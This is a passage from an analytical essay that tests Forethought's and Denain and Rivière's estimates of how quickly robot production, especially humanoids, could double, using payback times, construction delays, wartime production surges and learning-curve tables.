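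Both figures should be in trillions, not billions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts manufacturing's value added that year at $2.68 trillion. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private business buildings, equipment and other fixed assets at $33.7 trillion. Manufacturing's share would be a plausible 16% at $5.4 trillion, but almost zero at $5.4 billion. The misprint affects both figures equally, so it doesn't change the two-year result.

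Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. Two years looks too short because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the ratio leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought thinks better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. It concludes that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

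The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours as an average person and be twice as productive, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.

Forethought gives two reasons why the real doubling time would be longer than five months. The first is that doubling that fast would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense. The second is that a robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots had to build a new factory for every doubling, and doubled every year, the cost would be spread over only one year.

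An example shows the effect. Suppose $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 cost pays for buildings and machines spread over ten years. With a doubling time of T years, that part rises to $200,000 ÷ T, and the robot has to earn back the whole amount in the same T years:

240,000 × T = 80,000 + 200,000 ÷ T

The solution is about 1.1 years. If buildings and machines were 10% of the cost, it would be ten months, and at 40% it would be 17 months. After these corrections, Forethought estimates one to two years. It then halves the figure, back to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

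The paper's main text says the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but its appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". The arguments just before that conclusion, such as the help robots would get from people and existing factories, mostly support a shorter time. Over ten years, the number of robots would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, but only about tenfold if it doubled every three years.

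### Testing the estimates

The five-month payback depends on today's wages, so it is a poor guide to how long robots take to make robots. If robots became so common that an hour of their labour sold for $1, a robot working 8,000 hours a year would need more than twelve years to earn $100,000, even though it would be just as good at building robots as before.

Counting hours of work is more direct. If half of the $100,000 is labour at $30 an hour, making the robot and everything in it takes about 1,700 hours. A robot working around the clock at a person's pace would finish in two and a half months, and one working at a third of that pace would take seven or eight. So even fairly slow robots could do the labour needed to copy themselves quickly. The buildings and machines they work with are a bigger obstacle.

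The payback time also depends on the robot being very good. Many current robots don't reach a third of a person's speed. A robot that reached that speed and worked three times the hours would do one person's work, earn $40,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself.

Construction time slows the whole process. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months in China when money is no object, though ten to twelve is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. If new capital starts to produce only after a delay of L years, the yearly growth rate g satisfies:

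g = (1 ÷ payback time) × e^(−gL)

The doubling time is then 0.69 ÷ g. This table gives it in months for three payback times.

| Time for capital to produce its own value | No delay | Nine-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 year | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 years | 17 | 22 | 29 |

If new machines start adding to output at once, as in the cooperative version of the lunar factory, the doubling time is shorter than the payback time. With a nine-month delay, cutting the payback time from two years to five months makes robots multiply less than three times as fast. The number of robots could therefore double in about a year if construction were quick and the robots were very productive. With American manufacturing's two-year ratio and ordinary Western building times, doubling would take two to two and a half years.

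Another weakness, which Forethought acknowledges, is that its estimates treat all capital as if it could grow at the same speed. If robots double every year but depend on chip factories or mines that double every four, growth will eventually slow to the four-year pace. How soon this happens depends on how much of the slow-growing capital robots use at the start. If robot makers initially used 2% of a mineral's supply, they could outbid other buyers and double every year for nearly six years, a 50-fold expansion, before mining limited their growth.

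Growth in the first years could therefore be much faster than true self-copying would allow, because robot makers could take over factories, suppliers and workers from other industries. At very large volumes, these would run out. A billion robots a year at $10,000 each, as in Todd's fastest scenario, would be worth $10 trillion, nearly four times the value added by all American manufacturing in 2022.

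### How fast people have scaled up production

Denain and Rivière tried to predict production without any help from robots that build robots. They began with current output.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | – |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Industrial and other arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 10–16 months |
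| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10–16 months |

Continuing these trends to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend a poor guide because it starts from only a few hundred machines. They trust the figure for four-legged robots more because customers use those robots for inspection and security.

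The last column of the table comes from wars. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold during it. Tank production went from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold in the United States, and from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold in the Soviet Union. American and European production of artillery shells, which had been flat, grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In these cases the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2, and Denain and Rivière apply the same factor to robots. (For arms, the low end works out at about 20 months, not 16.)

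Two other cases fall outside this range. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry still took four years. Growth in small attack drone production rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year, although output now exceeds two million drones a year. The comparison could overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Wartime governments can order factories to change what they make, but a robot that replaced workers might attract far more money than tanks did.

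They then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when makers might be producing 200,000 humanoids a year. At the wartime growth rates, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate based on factories and reducers was lower. They called 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and said that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. New factories would not open until well into 2028, so makers would have only about two years of full-speed growth.

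Those numbers imply that output would double every 9 to 12 months in the cautious case and every 6 to 8 months in the plausible one. So for a few years, humans running ordinary factories might expand humanoid production at least as fast as Forethought thinks self-copying robots would double. Figure reports raising its output from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Humanoid production can grow this fast because the industry is still tiny and can draw on much larger ones.

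Denain and Rivière estimate that building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to construct the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If they each worked 2,000 hours a year, the operating staff could spend only 8 to 24 hours on each robot, well below the 40 to 60 hours of manual assembly that Evidence Engineering estimates for humanoids. Agility plans 500 staff for a 70,000-square-foot factory, and with the same number of staff per square foot, the 20 factories would need nearly 800,000. A shortage of workers is therefore a more serious possibility than Denain and Rivière suggest.

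### How learning would speed up growth

Each doubling of production also makes robots cheaper, if Wright's law holds. Forethought argues that when robots take half as much effort to make, they can multiply twice as fast. It expects the effort to halve after every one to five doublings. Growth would therefore speed up, unlike in the lunar factory, where every copy takes as long as the last.

The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take, starting from a doubling time of one year. The last column assumes that no doubling can take less than nine months because of construction.

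| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with the nine-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 0% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 3 | about 20% | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 7.8 years |

The learning rate in the second row is close to that of Unitree's four-legged robots, and the third is Todd's assumption for humanoids. The difference between these learning rates matters if there is no limit on construction, but with the limit all three take nearly eight years.

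There must be some limit to how short the doubling time can get, because without one, a 20% learning rate would fit an infinite number of doublings into less than five years. Forethought uses biology to estimate that limit, and suggests that robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But flies grow from food that is already chemically similar to their bodies, while a robot industry has to start from ore. Freitas and Merkle's formula also suggests that small size accounts for much of the speed at which flies multiply.

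The nine-month limit is rougher than the biological one, because a company can start its next factory before it finishes the last. Better robots could also speed up construction, but they would first have to become useful on building sites.
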